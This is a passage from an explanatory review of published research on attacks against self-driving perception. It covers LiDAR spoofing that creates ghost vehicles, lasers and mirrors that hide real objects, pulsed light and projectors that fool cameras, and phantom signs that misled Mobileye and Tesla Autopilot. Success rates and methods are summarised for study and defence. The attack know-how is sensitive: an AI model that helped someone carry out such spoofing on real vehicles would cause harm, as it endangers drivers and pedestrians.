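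Apollo classified every successful ghost as a vehicle, although the search was designed only to produce an obstacle. Cao and colleagues examined one of these ghosts and found that they had injected 20 of its 283 points. The other 263, more than nine-tenths of the total, were correct measurements of the road surface. Apollo included them in the vehicle because it summarises each grid cell in a few numbers, which lose much of the information about each point's height.

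The laser attack also targeted a different LiDAR model from the one that recorded the street. Baidu's recordings came from a 64-beam Velodyne. Cao and colleagues argue that the two models work on the same principle, so an attack on one should extend to the other, but they did not aim a laser at the 64-beam model.

### Braking in a simulator

Cao and colleagues fed successful attacks into Apollo's simulator, Sim-control, to see whether a ghost object would change how the car drove. Sim-control replays recorded sensor data and shows the driving software's decisions.

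In the first scenario, a ghost object appeared close in front of a moving car. Apollo braked, and the car's speed dropped from 43 km/h to zero within a second. Apollo can overtake an obstacle instead of stopping, but only when it has enough room, and this ghost was too close.

In the second, the ghost appeared while the car was waiting at a red light, and the car stayed where it was when the light turned green. Apollo can also steer around a stationary obstacle, but again the ghost was too close for that. Cao and colleagues call this a freezing attack and suggest that someone could use it to block traffic, since a stationary car is easy to keep targeting.

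Sim-control has no physics engine, so the simulated car does exactly what the software plans. Stopping from 43 km/h in one second requires an average deceleration of about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity, which is more than ordinary tyres normally allow on a dry road. The simulation is therefore good evidence that the planner would order an emergency stop, but it cannot show how a real car would come to rest or whether the car behind would hit it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly demonstrate the attack in the real world, where an attacker would have to keep a laser aimed precisely at a sensor on a moving car.

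### Why 60 points can pass for a car

Apart from the problem of aiming, the attack required inside knowledge of the detector, and points designed for one detector did not work on others. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) tailored 20 sets of points that deceived version 5.0 of Apollo, but none of them worked on either of the two other detectors they tried.

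Sun and colleagues were also puzzled that the attack worked. A real car just in front of a 64-beam LiDAR returns about 2,000 points, yet the attack had created a ghost with only 60. They looked for situations in which a detector should recognise a car from very few points, and found two. The car may be far away, where the beams have spread out, or it may be nearby but mostly hidden, as when a van blocks the view of everything but one corner.

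A good detector has to recognise cars that return few points because they are far away or partly hidden. Sparse points are believable only in those situations, since the laser would strike the whole rear surface of a close, unobstructed car and return a dense patch of points. Sun and colleagues suspected that detectors had learned to recognise sparse cars without learning when a car should look sparse.

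Sun and colleagues tested this by moving real cars within recorded scans. From KITTI, a public collection of driving data, they chose 100 scans that each contained a partly hidden car. They moved that car's points to a few metres in front of the LiDAR, with nothing in between. A real car could not produce those points there, because nothing was left to hide its missing parts. All three detectors reported every moved car, and in 99.5% of cases their confidence changed by less than 10%. The researchers did the same with 100 cars more than 30 metres away. The detectors again reported them all, and in 99.5% of cases their confidence changed by less than 7.5%.

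The three detectors represent the main designs of the time. Apollo 5.0 places the points on a grid viewed from above. PointPillars, which the open-source driving platform Autoware uses, sorts them into vertical columns, and PointRCNN processes the individual points. All three draw a box around the whole car even when they have data for only part of it. Sun and colleagues suggest that the networks learn to do this from the visible part alone, because they detect patterns among neighbouring points and the object hiding the car is some distance away. The networks also learn to recognise a car in the same way wherever it is, so its distance has little effect on how many points they require.

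An attacker could therefore imitate the points of a hidden or distant car and make them appear close by, without knowing how any particular detector worked. Sun and colleagues prepared 100 sets of points taken from real hidden cars in the recordings, and another 100 by simulating how a LiDAR would scan a computer model of a car. Each set contained up to 200 points, the most that their improved laser equipment could reliably produce. They digitally added these sets to about 15,000 KITTI scans and counted a success whenever the detector reported a vehicle at the intended place with at least its normal level of confidence.

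The attack succeeded over 80% of the time on each detector with more than 60 spoofed points, and the rate levelled off at around 85% with more than 80. The simulated sets of points worked about as well as the real ones, so an attacker would not need recordings of actual cars.

Only a small part of this work used a laser. Sun and colleagues shone one at a VLP-16 in their laboratory to produce two carefully shaped sets of points, one of 140 points and one of 47. They made only two because their equipment could position points only to within about 10 centimetres. They then inserted the recorded points into the KITTI scans in the same way as the computer-made ones. The success rates were 88% on Apollo, 98% on PointPillars and 75% on PointRCNN. On the project's website, *The Phantom of LiDAR-based Perception*, they answer "Yes and no" when asked whether they tested the attack in the real world,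 and explain that road tests were too expensive.

As a baseline, Sun and colleagues used points spoofed with a laser but not arranged to resemble a car. Such points had produced no obstacles in the 2019 attack on Apollo 2.5, but they worked much better on Apollo 5.0 than on the other two detectors. The newer version of Apollo was apparently easier to deceive with crude points than the older one. The number of false points needed to create a ghost object, and how carefully they must be arranged, therefore depend on the detector and can change with a software update.

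Two further experiments support the explanation. Sun and colleagues saved copies of PointPillars and PointRCNN at different stages of training and found that the attack worked better on the copies that were more accurate on ordinary data. One would expect this if training rewards a detector for finding sparse cars and never penalises it for accepting impossible ones. They also retrained both detectors with examples of the attack included. The attack's success rate fell only from 84% to 70% on PointPillars and from 88% to 80% on PointRCNN, and both detectors became considerably worse at finding the hardest real cars, including heavily hidden ones. A detector that simply rejects sparse clusters of points more often will miss real vehicles. To do better, it has to take account of what stands in front of those clusters, which is the idea behind the defences Sun and colleagues then proposed.

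They expect the flaw to affect any detector with a similar overall design. This is plausible because three quite different designs shared it, but all three were open-source programs and none was the complete perception system of a working robotaxi. The evidence about lasers is even narrower, because after 2015 these studies attacked only one model of LiDAR, the VLP-16. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues later objected in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* that the field had relied on this model and on capabilities that nobody had validated.

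### Where the fault lies

The false points came from the LiDAR, which timed each pulse correctly. Its only error was to treat the pulses as light reflected from a surface. The detector then made a separate error, for a different reason, when it identified a few dozen of these points as a whole car.

A LiDAR that could reject foreign pulses would have stopped all four attacks at the start, but the detectors would still have had their flaw. Sun and colleagues showed this by moving genuine LiDAR points from hidden and distant cars to the wrong place, without using a laser or a spoofed signal.

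If the detector accounted for occlusion, sixty points would no longer be enough to create a nearby car, even if the LiDAR were as vulnerable as before. Most of the car would be missing, with nothing in front to hide it. This would protect against the equipment of 2020 but not against every possible attacker. Sun and colleagues concede that if someone could inject around 1,500 points arranged like those of a real car, no detector could distinguish the fake from a real car using the point cloud alone, and the safest response would be to brake. The detector would then be processing false data correctly, and the error would be entirely in the LiDAR's measurements.

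Even a LiDAR that recognised its own pulses could report false points. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes experiments in which a person drove a LiDAR-equipped car towards mirrors, with no other laser involved. The LiDAR's pulses bounced off a mirror, struck another object and returned by the same route. The LiDAR's calculation treated the path as straight, which placed the points behind the mirror, where there was nothing. This happened in every trial, and with several mirrors the false points formed a cluster of about the size and shape of a real vehicle. A code in each pulse would not help, since the pulses came from the LiDAR itself and their travel times were correct. Petit and colleagues had mentioned the problem of reflections ten years earlier.

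The success of the ghost-vehicle attacks is therefore best attributed to two faulty inferences, one in the LiDAR and one in the detector. The LiDAR's inference relied on the light it received being its own, and the detector's relied on sparse points having an innocent explanation. Both conditions normally hold on the road, but neither the sensor nor the software checked them. The attacks of 2019 and 2020 required both conditions to fail, and correcting either inference would have prevented the ghosts that the researchers produced.

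These results do not contradict any of the three assumptions about independent sensors, because every experiment tested a single LiDAR and left the camera alone. Cao and colleagues recommend sensor fusion as a defence but warn that it "requires the majority of sensors to be functioning correctly". A car with one camera and one LiDAR no longer meets that condition once either is deceived.

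## Hiding real objects from LiDAR

A removal attack hides a real object from the car's software. A ghost object mainly causes needless braking, but a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may not brake at all. *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (Hau, Co and colleagues, 2021) considers removal more dangerous because it is more likely to cause a fatal collision. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) also ranks removal as more dangerous.

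However, a removal attack has to last longer than one that creates a ghost object. A ghost that lasts a second can cause an emergency stop, but a real object must stay hidden until the car can no longer avoid it. According to Zhang and colleagues, a removal attack ends in a collision only if it continues with little interruption and works at close range on a moving target, and only if the car's sensor fusion gives the LiDAR the most weight.

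The two attacks also leave different evidence. A ghost adds points to the data, and software can check whether they are dense enough for a car at that distance. A removal may leave no points to check, only indirect clues such as a gap in the scan where the LiDAR should at least have measured the road.

### What a missing echo can mean

*Invisible but Detected*, a 2025 study of reflective materials by Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, lists three ordinary reasons for a missing echo. A nearer object may block the pulse, which leaves an area without points behind it, called a shadow. The nearest surface may be beyond the LiDAR's range, which is 50 to 200 metres for the models in the study. Or the surface may send too little light back, because it is transparent, absorbs infrared or reflects the pulse in another direction. Interference from an attacker is a fourth possible reason, and the LiDAR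 records nothing in all four cases.

Even an empty road produces points in the point cloud, because the asphalt reflects the beams that point downwards. Missing road points are therefore unusual, but they do not necessarily mean that anything is wrong. A wet road can reflect the beams away from the sensor like a mirror, so a car that stopped for every gap would often stop in the rain.

### Overwhelming the receiver

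The crudest way to hide an object is to blind the LiDAR. Shin and colleagues did this in 2017 to a Velodyne VLP-16 in a basement. A weak light produced many false points at random distances, which they think happened because the light raised the background level until ordinary fluctuations crossed the sensor's detection threshold. A stronger light blinded the LiDAR completely in one direction, and a metal plate about 40 centimetres square vanished from the point cloud. The experiment was a before-and-after demonstration with no success rate, and it did not include an object detector or a moving car.

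The LiDAR's receiver is narrow and rotates, so blinding affects only a fan-shaped part of its view. To hide an object, the attacker's light must come from roughly the same direction as the object. Blinding needs no precise timing or knowledge of the car's software, but it is easy to notice in the data. Shin and colleagues suggest that a car could respond by ignoring the blinded direction, slowing down and moving to the roadside, but they add that this could be dangerous on a crowded road.

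### Moving an object's points

A spoofing attack can remove points more selectively. The LiDAR in the 2015 experiments kept the real wall's echo as well as the copies, but many LiDARs on self-driving cars keep only the strongest echo in each direction by default. On those LiDARs, a false echo replaces the real one if it is stronger.

Hau and colleagues used this rule to make an object's points appear to move. They placed false points some distance behind the object, in the same directions as its real points. The real points disappeared, so the detector had fewer points for recognising the object.

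The researchers altered recorded scans from KITTI instead of using a laser. They assumed an attacker could inject up to 200 points within a 10-degree sector, as earlier laser experiments had suggested. They chose which points to move at random, then ran two detectors, PointRCNN and Point-GNN, on 3,769 scenes. With 200 points moved, both detectors found fewer than a quarter of the pedestrians and cyclists.

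Cars were harder to hide than cyclists and pedestrians. At KITTI's middle level of difficulty, PointRCNN's average precision fell from 79 to 31 for cars and from 56 to 9 for cyclists. Average precision is a score out of 100 that rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises false reports. Cyclists and pedestrians are smaller and return fewer points, so the same 200 points make up a larger share of the total.

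For the same reason, the attack worked better on distant objects. Within 11 metres the detectors still missed more objects than usual, but Hau and colleagues say the effect was not drastic. An approaching car would therefore have more chances to detect the object, although a fast car might need to detect it from far away to stop in time.

### Deleting the points

Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023), in *You Can't See Me*, used a real laser to remove points from the data altogether. They exploited a second rule, which discards any point closer to the sensor than a set distance, typically a metre or less. Measurements at that range are unreliable, and many are reflections from rain or the car's own roof. The LiDAR applies this filter, and the driving software often applies it again.

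Cao and colleagues made false echoes appear inside the discarded zone. The LiDAR kept each false echo because it was stronger than the real one, and the filter then deleted it for being too close, so neither echo reached the detector. Each rule is reasonable on its own, since a strong echo usually comes from a nearby obstacle and a point a few centimetres from the sensor is rarely an obstacle, but together they let an attacker erase real measurements. The attacker does not need to know how the detector works or arrange the false points in a convincing shape. The attack also worked when the researchers set the LiDAR to record two echoes per pulse.

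They tested it on a VLP-16, first indoors with the equipment 2.5 metres away. It removed every point in a sector of about 45 degrees, thousands in all, and hid a traffic cone at 2, 3 and 4 metres. Outdoors, at distances of up to 10 metres, the attack removed fewer points as the distance grew, and fewer by day than by night. In another outdoor test, a person walked past 4 metres in front of a stationary car with the LiDAR on its roof. Autoware did not detect the person at all while they were in the targeted sector.

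The researchers also drove a car at about 5 km/h towards a traffic cone 5 metres ahead. The attack removed at least 90% of the cone's points in 92.7% of cases, and all of them in 83.6%. These figures measure missing points, not missed objects or collisions. Later studies tested removal attacks on newer LiDARs and at higher driving speeds.

A detector can miss an object even when some of the object's LiDAR points remain. Cao and colleagues digitally removed points from 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles in the KITTI dataset, at distances of 6 to 28 metres. On average, Apollo and PointPillars stopped detecting the pedestrians when the attack covered less than half of the angle needed to remove all their points.

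To study collisions, the researchers used a simulator in which Apollo drove at up to 32 km/h towards a pedestrian or a stopped car. Without an attack, Apollo stopped more than 10 metres short. When the attack hid the obstacle, Apollo kept accelerating, and it could hit the obstacle even if the attack hid it for only 40% of the journey. The outcome depends on how far away the obstacle is when it reappears. A car moving at speed v and slowing at a constant rate a needs a distance of

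v² / (2a)

to stop. At 32 km/h, with a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, that is about 6.6 metres, plus the distance the car covers before the brakes act. An attacker who hides the obstacle early but loses aim 20 metres before it may achieve nothing. The simulation assumed that the attack removed every point in the targeted sector, which the laser did not always manage on a moving car.

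### When the camera still has a clear view

Cao and colleagues did not interfere with the camera, so its images still contained every hidden object. They tested three systems that combine a camera with a LiDAR on the same 200 KITTI objects and measured how many each system detected.

| Fusion system | Pedestrians, no attack | Pedestrians, all LiDAR points removed | Vehicles, no attack | Vehicles, all LiDAR points removed |
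|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum-ConvNet | 73% | 4% | 72% | 6% |
| AVOD | 80% | 3% | 82% | 8% |
| Autoware | 63% | 0% | 44% | 0% |

The working camera could not make up for the missing LiDAR data in Frustum-ConvNet, AVOD or Autoware, although the three systems combine camera and LiDAR data differently. Frustum-ConvNet is a cascaded design, AVOD fuses features, and Autoware matches finished detections. After the attack, Autoware had a camera detection but no LiDAR detection to match it with.

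At least for these three systems, the results contradict recoverability, the assumption that one correct sensor is enough. The attack affected only the LiDAR, so the results do not contradict the assumption that an attacker cannot mislead all the sensors at once.

The scoring may overstate the failure. For the first two systems, a detection counted only if its 3D box closely overlapped the true one, so a correctly recognised pedestrian at a poorly estimated distance counted as a miss. The experiment shows that the fused output missed the objects, but not whether the camera's own detector did, so a car that braked for any pedestrian detected by the camera might still have stopped.

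### The traces that removal leaves

The 2023 attack leaves an empty wedge in the point cloud, where even the road is missing. Cao and colleagues wrote a check that flags any scan with a gap more than one degree wide. It detected all 3,000 simulated attacks and passed 99.98% of about 7,480 normal KITTI scans. But it cannot detect the attack by Hau and colleagues, which moves points farther away and leaves no gap.

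An earlier defence by Hau and colleagues has the opposite weakness. It looks for a hidden object's shadow and then for leftover points that could belong to the object. When Cao and colleagues tried it on 80 pedestrians and vehicles whose points they had removed completely, it detected none of them, because there were no leftover points.

A defence against ghosts can make it slightly easier to hide real objects. Sun and colleagues proposed a check that rejects a reported vehicle if its points are too sparse to be believable. If an attacker erases most of a real vehicle's points, the check rejects that vehicle as a ghost. With this defence added to PointPillars, Cao and colleagues could hide a vehicle by clearing an average of 8.0 degrees of the view instead of 8.8, and a pedestrian by clearing 2.7 degrees instead of 3.3.

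### Mirrors and misleading gaps

An attacker can also use a mirror to remove echoes without sending any light. Most surfaces scatter a laser pulse in many directions, so some of it returns to the LiDAR, but a mirror reflects nearly all of it in one direction, usually away from the LiDAR.

*Seeing is Deceiving*, the 2025 study that produced false points with mirrors, also used a mirror to hide an object. The researchers put a traffic cone 4 metres in front of a stationary car with an Ouster OS1-128 LiDAR on its roof, and stood a mirror between the cone and the car. They tested four mirror angles twice each, and the cone was missing from the point cloud every time.

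Autoware marked the cone's position as free space. According to the study, the mirror redirected the pulses to the ground, and Autoware treated the echoes as open road. The mirror, also an obstacle, was missing from Autoware's map too. The study argues that replaced data is harder to notice than a gap, because many checks look for missing measurements. However, a thermal camera showed the mirror as a cool rectangle on the warmer road.

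The researchers let Autoware drive the car only in the tests with false objects. The removal tests show that a mirror can erase an obstacle from the software's map, but no car drove into an obstacle during those tests. All the tests took place in clear, dry weather with one model of LiDAR.

Kobayashi and colleagues laid reflective sheets flat on the road in an attack they call Shadow Hack. They first measured how well different materials removed road points from the data of five LiDARs. Mirror sheets removed between 96.5% and 99.8% of these points on average, depending on the LiDAR. However, a material that hides a surface from one LiDAR may fail against another. Infrared-absorbing cloth removed 99.5% of the points for the VLP-16, but less than 10% at most distances for three of the other models.

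The missing points made detectors report a car on an empty road. In outdoor tests with an Ouster OS1-64, PointPillars reported a false car in every scan at 10 metres and in 98% of scans at 15 metres, but in none at 5, 20 or 25 metres. A second detector, SECOND-IoU, reported one in 98% of scans at 10 metres and 12% at 20 metres, but in none at 5, 15 or 25 metres.

Kobayashi and colleagues trace this error to the training data. The people who labelled KITTI also had camera images, so they marked some cars that the LiDAR had not measured. Of 28,242 labelled cars, 332 have no LiDAR points and about a tenth have ten or fewer. A detector trained on these examples can learn that a gap in the points may be a car. The attack failed against versions of PointPillars trained on nuScenes and Lyft, two datasets that label only objects with LiDAR points. It also became much less effective after the researchers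 relabelled KITTI in a similar way.

Missing echoes can therefore make the software miss a real object or report one that isn't there. In the 2023 experiments, it failed to report a person standing in the gap, while in Shadow Hack it reported a car in an empty gap. Kobayashi and colleagues propose discarding any reported object whose box contains too few points. With suitable settings, this stopped the attack in all 111 scans they tried and hardly changed the detector's accuracy on normal data. But the same rule would discard a real car if an attacker had removed its points.

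### Adding more LiDARs

If an attacker hides an object from one LiDAR, another with the same view may still measure it. Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues tested this in 2025 in *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks*, using simulated cars with one, two or three LiDARs. In the two-LiDAR setup, the second sensor sat about 7 centimetres above or below the first, and in the three-LiDAR setup, the extra sensors sat about 55 centimetres to either side. Their views overlapped almost completely, and Autoware merged all the points before running its detector.

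Lee and colleagues simulated the 2021 point-moving attack and the 2023 point-deleting attack in 3,115 scenes. They counted an attack as successful if the detector missed an object it had found without the attack. The table shows how much lower the success rate of the strongest attacks on vehicles was than against a single LiDAR.

| Attack | Two LiDARs | Three LiDARs |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the points | About 75% fewer successes | About 83% fewer successes |
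| Deleting the points | About 65% fewer successes | About 83% fewer successes |

These are relative reductions. If an attack hid 60 of 100 vehicles from a single LiDAR, an 83% reduction would leave about 10 hidden. Some attacks still succeeded even though at least one LiDAR had an undisturbed view. However, a vehicle also counted as missed if the detector placed its box too inaccurately.

The results for pedestrians are much weaker evidence. The reductions ranged from 55% to 100%, but with one LiDAR the detector found fewer than 5% of pedestrians even without an attack. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a poor match between the detector's training data and the simulated pedestrians, and draw no firm conclusion.

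Merging the points from two LiDARs helps against attacks that remove points, because the second LiDAR fills in the points the first has lost. It doesn't protect as well against fake objects, because false points from one LiDAR stay in the merged data.

The simulation also assumed that the attacker could reach only the central LiDAR, so the other sensors worked normally in every test, including the one 7 centimetres away. Because the tests assumed that no one would attack several sensors at once, the results cannot support that assumption. Lee and colleagues knew of no published attack that synchronised several spoofing devices, and they say an attacker would need a device for every LiDAR with a view of the object.

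To spoof several LiDARs, an attacker has to match the timing of each one. Blinding doesn't require this timing, and Shin and colleagues had warned that an attacker could blind several LiDARs at once. A mirror placed between a traffic cone and the car can deflect the pulses of every LiDAR on the roof, so the attacker needs no equipment for individual sensors.

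## Projected images and other optical attacks on cameras

Every camera depends on light from outside, which an attacker can change. A camera does not time echoes, so an attacker cannot use a laser to give it a false distance, as they can with a LiDAR. Blinding floods the camera with light until it can no longer record the scene. A lens artefact is a patch of light that appears in the wrong part of the image because of reflections inside the lens. An altered sign is a real road sign that someone has changed, for example with stickers. A phantom is a flat projected or displayed image that a camera system treats as a real object.

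| Attack | Does the image match the scene? | Where the error begins |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding | No, the added light hides part or all of it | In the camera |
| Lens artefact | No, light appears where the scene had none | In the lens |
| Altered sign | Yes, including the alteration | In the software |
| Phantom | Yes, including the projected or displayed picture | In the software |

Better optics would help against blinding and lens artefacts, but would only record a phantom more sharply.

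### Blinding

Petit and colleagues, who made the false walls in 2015, also tested attacks on a Mobileye C2-270, a driver-assistance camera that sits behind the windscreen and warns the driver about pedestrians, lane departures and short following distances. In the laboratory, they pointed the camera at a checkerboard and shone a laser pointer and lamps at the camera, with the lamps up to two metres away. The laser hid the checkerboard. In a brightly lit room, most of the lamps hardly changed the picture because the camera had already reduced its sensitivity to light.

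Cameras need time to adjust their exposure, and a second experiment exploited this by switching the light on suddenly. In a dark room, an infrared lamp half a metre away made the picture almost useless for 5.3 seconds. The lamp was on for about five of those seconds, and the picture recovered 0.3 seconds after it went off. A car at 30 metres per second travels 9 metres in that 0.3 seconds. The camera did not recover from the laser at all.

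These figures measure changes in the picture, not missed warnings. Petit and colleagues mention that the C2-270 stopped recognising a vehicle with several lamps mounted on it, but they give no success rate. They also note that oncoming headlights can have a similar effect at night, because the camera lowers its exposure and loses a pedestrian in the dark background. The laser beam was narrower than the lens, so it could reach only one camera at a time, but a wider beam could hit several.

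### Darkening a picture by adding light

Many newer cameras use high dynamic range (HDR) to record the bright and dark parts of a scene together. In a common version, the camera takes several exposures in quick succession, short ones for the bright areas and long ones for the dark areas, and merges them into one picture. This method relies on the lighting staying the same across the exposures.

Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, violated this assumption with pulsed light, which reached some exposures more than others. The merging software then combined inconsistent versions of the same scene. On some cameras this made the picture darker, even though the attack had added light.

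They tested seven cameras indoors and compared the pulses with steady light and with irregular flashing. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames were at least 80% darker than under steady light, and on a Wyze security camera about a third were. But the steady light had itself brightened the picture. The Wyze camera's median brightness was 11.2 in the dim room, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under the pulses, so its typical attacked frame was only slightly darker than one taken with no added light. Still, the pulses made the Wyze camera switch on its own spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten trials, while the steady light and the irregular flashing never did.

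Other cameras produced brighter images or lost contrast in places. More than a quarter of the frames from a camera without HDR also darkened by at least half, so HDR's merging of exposures cannot explain every effect.

The only test in a car used a comma 3X, which runs the open-source driver-assistance software OpenPilot. The car was parked outdoors, with the light source three metres from the camera. The area around a traffic cone became severely darker in 23% of frames. OpenPilot's screen showed neither the planned path nor the blocked-path warning that it had shown without the pulses. Domeke and colleagues do not say which component failed, because they could not see inside the software. Because the car was parked, the test also did not establish what would have happened while driving. In their simulations, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres. By day, it stayed below about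 8% even at the closest range.

Each exposure in this attack accurately recorded the light that arrived during it. The error began when the camera merged the exposures as if they showed one unchanging scene. The detector received only the merged image, so it could not check the individual exposures.

### A sign that exists only in the lens

Photographs taken towards the sun often show a row of coloured polygons. Most of the light passes straight through the lens, but a little bounces between the pieces of glass and lands elsewhere on the image sensor. Photographers call these polygons ghosts, but they are unrelated to the ghost objects in a point cloud.

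In *GhostImage*, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) found that a projector could put a recognisable picture into one of these patches. The projector can stand to one side, even outside the camera's view, and its reflection will appear in another part of the image. This avoids blocking a road sign, as a projector pointed at the camera from the sign's direction would. In one demonstration, the widely used detector YOLOv3 identified a projected stop sign in the image, although there was no stop sign in the scene. The bright projector also made the camera lower its exposure, which darkened the real scene and made the false sign stand out.

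Man and colleagues tested two kinds of attack on a neural network that recognised eight types of road sign. A creation attack adds a sign that is not there, and an alteration attack changes how the network classifies a real one.

| Distance from projector to camera | Creation succeeded | Alteration succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 41% | 33% |
| 3 metres | 34% | 34% |
| 5 metres | 10% | 0% |

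A network guessing at random among eight signs would pick the intended one about 12.5% of the time, so the attack did no better than chance at five metres. The patch of light inside the lens is tiny, and as the projector moves away, fewer of its pixels fit into the patch, until the sign is only a few blocks of colour.

These results are for an attacker who knows the type of camera but not the network. Man and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the network fully and can compute patterns that the network would misread even at low resolution. This attack succeeded 100% of the time at some distances. The computed patterns did not have to look like a sign to a person, so the attack relied on two errors, the false patch in the image and the network's misreading of it. The attacker would also have to keep the projector aimed at the camera, which is hard to do from a few metres away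 as the car passes.

### Projected road signs

It is easier to put the false sign in the scene and let the camera record it normally. Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019), in *MobilBye*, did this with a Mobileye 630 PRO, a windscreen camera with a small display. The device shows the driver speed limits and warnings but does not control the car.

Other researchers had already used stickers and graffiti to make neural networks misread real signs. Nassi and colleagues objected that those researchers had trained the networks themselves and knew how they worked. Their own target, the 630 PRO, was a commercial product that they treated as a black box.

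Nassi and colleagues drove a Renault Captur at about 25 km/h towards a screen on which they projected signs. The device accepted speed-limit signs in the wrong colours, including black and white, but rejected all seven wrong shapes they tried, including a triangle and a star. They also projected 21 speed limits that real signs do not use. The device ignored 15 of them, but it read 69 as 60, 71 as 70, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110. They conclude that the device does not ignore incorrect limits, but their table supports only the weaker claim that it ignores most of them and sometimes reports a similar real limit instead.

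A projected sign had to appear for only a tenth of a second. The projection worked at any hour, but best in the evening and at night, when there was less daylight. In a final test, a drone projected a sign beside a town street as the car drove past, and the Mobileye display showed a limit of 90 km/h where the real limit was 30. The harm would depend on how the driver responded, since the driver could see both the street and the display.

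### Phantoms in front of a Tesla

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance system), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested the Mobileye 630 PRO again, along with a car that acts on what its camera detects. The car was a Tesla Model X, tested with two generations of Autopilot hardware, HW 2.5 and HW 3. It had a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras.

| Phantom | System | Reaction |
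|---|---|---|
| Person projected onto the road | Tesla, HW 2.5 | Slowed from 18 to 14 mph |
| Lane markings projected onto the road | Tesla, HW 2.5 | Steered across the yellow line towards the oncoming lane |
| Stop sign in a video advertisement | Tesla, HW 3 | Stopped in the middle of the road |
| Projected road sign | Mobileye 630 PRO | Showed the driver a false notification |

The Tesla also displayed a projected car as a real one. The projections worked at night, when they were visible. An assistant held the projector for the Tesla tests because local law restricted drones.

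In the advertisement test, the researchers placed a 42-inch television on a campus road to simulate a digital billboard. They added a stop sign to one corner of a McDonald's advertisement and switched on Autopilot at the start of the road. The car stopped when the sign appeared.

Accounts differ on how long the sign was visible. The project's website gives 125 milliseconds for the Tesla, but Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) give 500 milliseconds in *Demo*, a short paper about this experiment. *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a WIRED article reprinted by Ben-Gurion University, reports that reliably fooling the Tesla took 0.42 seconds and the Mobileye device an eighth of a second (125 milliseconds). The longer figure is therefore more likely for the Tesla, and the website probably gave the Mobileye figure by mistake. Half a second is still short enough for a driver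 to miss a small sign in the corner of a screen.

How alarming the car's reactions were is debatable. Ben-Gurion University's *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot*, reprinted from Ars Technica, says the car mostly responded "pretty reasonably". It slowed by only 4 mph for the projected person. When it followed the false lane markings, the driver braked and took over, as the driver of a level 2 car should. But the article also cites a 2019 survey in which nearly half of drivers thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel while Autopilot was on, which makes the driver's takeover less reassuring.

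### How the companies replied

The researchers wrote to Tesla and Mobileye between May and October 2019. Neither accepted that there was a vulnerability, according to replies the researchers shared with Threatpost (*Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images*). Mobileye replied that there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw", because its system had detected an image of a street sign and should accept it.

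Tesla declined to comment on a car whose internal configuration the researchers had changed. They had switched on an experimental feature for recognising stop signs, and they left the stop-sign demonstration out of the first version of their paper. They told Threatpost that the change had not affected the braking or the lane crossing. In 2020, after the billboard experiments, Tesla said that Autopilot was for attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel. The researchers replied that many people do not use it that way.

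Mobileye's reply is correct about the recognition software, which did its job of finding pictures of signs in an image. But a driver wants to know the speed limit, and a picture of a sign is evidence of the limit only if a road authority put it there. Nassi and colleagues agree that phantoms are not bugs in the usual sense. They blame the detectors' training, which never required telling real objects from fake ones.

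*bAdvertisement* (2022) describes phantom signs hidden in printed advertisements. These signs stay visible for as long as the poster is up, so ignoring any sign that vanishes within a second, which might filter out brief phantoms, would not remove them.

### Why the radar did not prevent the reaction

The Tesla braked for a person projected onto the road, even though the image had no height and a radar should detect nothing there. According to Nassi and colleagues, the car treated the phantom as real when data from its camera and depth sensors conflicted. On the project's website, they suggest this is "probably the result of a 'better safe than sorry' policy". They inferred the policy from the car's behaviour, since they had no access to Tesla's reasons.

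Such a policy makes sense because a sensor's failure to detect something is often weak evidence that nothing is there. People reflect radar much more faintly than cars do, and ultrasonic sensors work only within a few metres. Requiring confirmation from a weaker sensor loses most of the benefit of the better one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a camera misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, a radar misses 1 in 10, and their errors are independent. A car that brakes when either sensor detects a pedestrian misses 1 in 10,000, while a car that waits for both misses 1,009 in 10,000.

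The costs of the two mistakes are unequal as well. If p is the probability that the pedestrian is real, braking is the better choice when

p × cost of hitting a person > (1 − p) × cost of a needless stop

If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the probability that a person is there is above about one in 1,000. A camera detection would usually put the probability above that threshold, even if the radar detected nothing. In a WIRED article that Ben-Gurion University reprinted, Nassi acknowledged that a system that ignored anything its other sensors had not confirmed would "probably have some accidents", and said that "mitigating phantoms comes with a price".

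The calculation works well while false detections are rare and harmless. An attacker can make them common at a place where stopping is dangerous, such as a fast road with a lorry close behind the car. The car has no way to detect that a needless stop is now much more harmful, or that the pedestrian is much less likely to be real.

Caution also doesn't explain two of the four reactions. Steering towards oncoming traffic is unsafe, but the car did it because the projected lane markings were its only evidence about the lane. Radar cannot detect paint, and it can measure a metal stop sign but not read it, so the Tesla effectively had one kind of sensor for lane markings and signs.

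The projected person is the clearest case in which a second sensor could have helped. Nobody had interfered with the radar, and it correctly detected no obstacle, but the combined system still reached the wrong answer. At least for the Tesla as built, this contradicts the assumption that a system can recover the right answer from the sensors that were not attacked. It does not contradict the assumption that an attacker cannot mislead all the sensors at once.

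Charlie Miller, who led autonomous vehicle security at the robotaxi company Cruise, objected that the attack would fail on most driverless cars because they carry LiDAR. "You can change an image on a billboard and lidar doesn't care", he told WIRED. The researchers had not tested a car with LiDAR, so they could not contradict him. His argument is strong for the projected person, because LiDAR would measure flat road where the camera detects a person. It is weaker for the stop sign, because a real stop sign is also a flat panel beside the road. LiDAR would confirm that a billboard is solid, but not whether the sign on it is genuine. Nassi and colleagues had conceded in 2019 that an attacker could defeat a check for flat projections by putting up a solid sign.

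### A wall painted to look like a road

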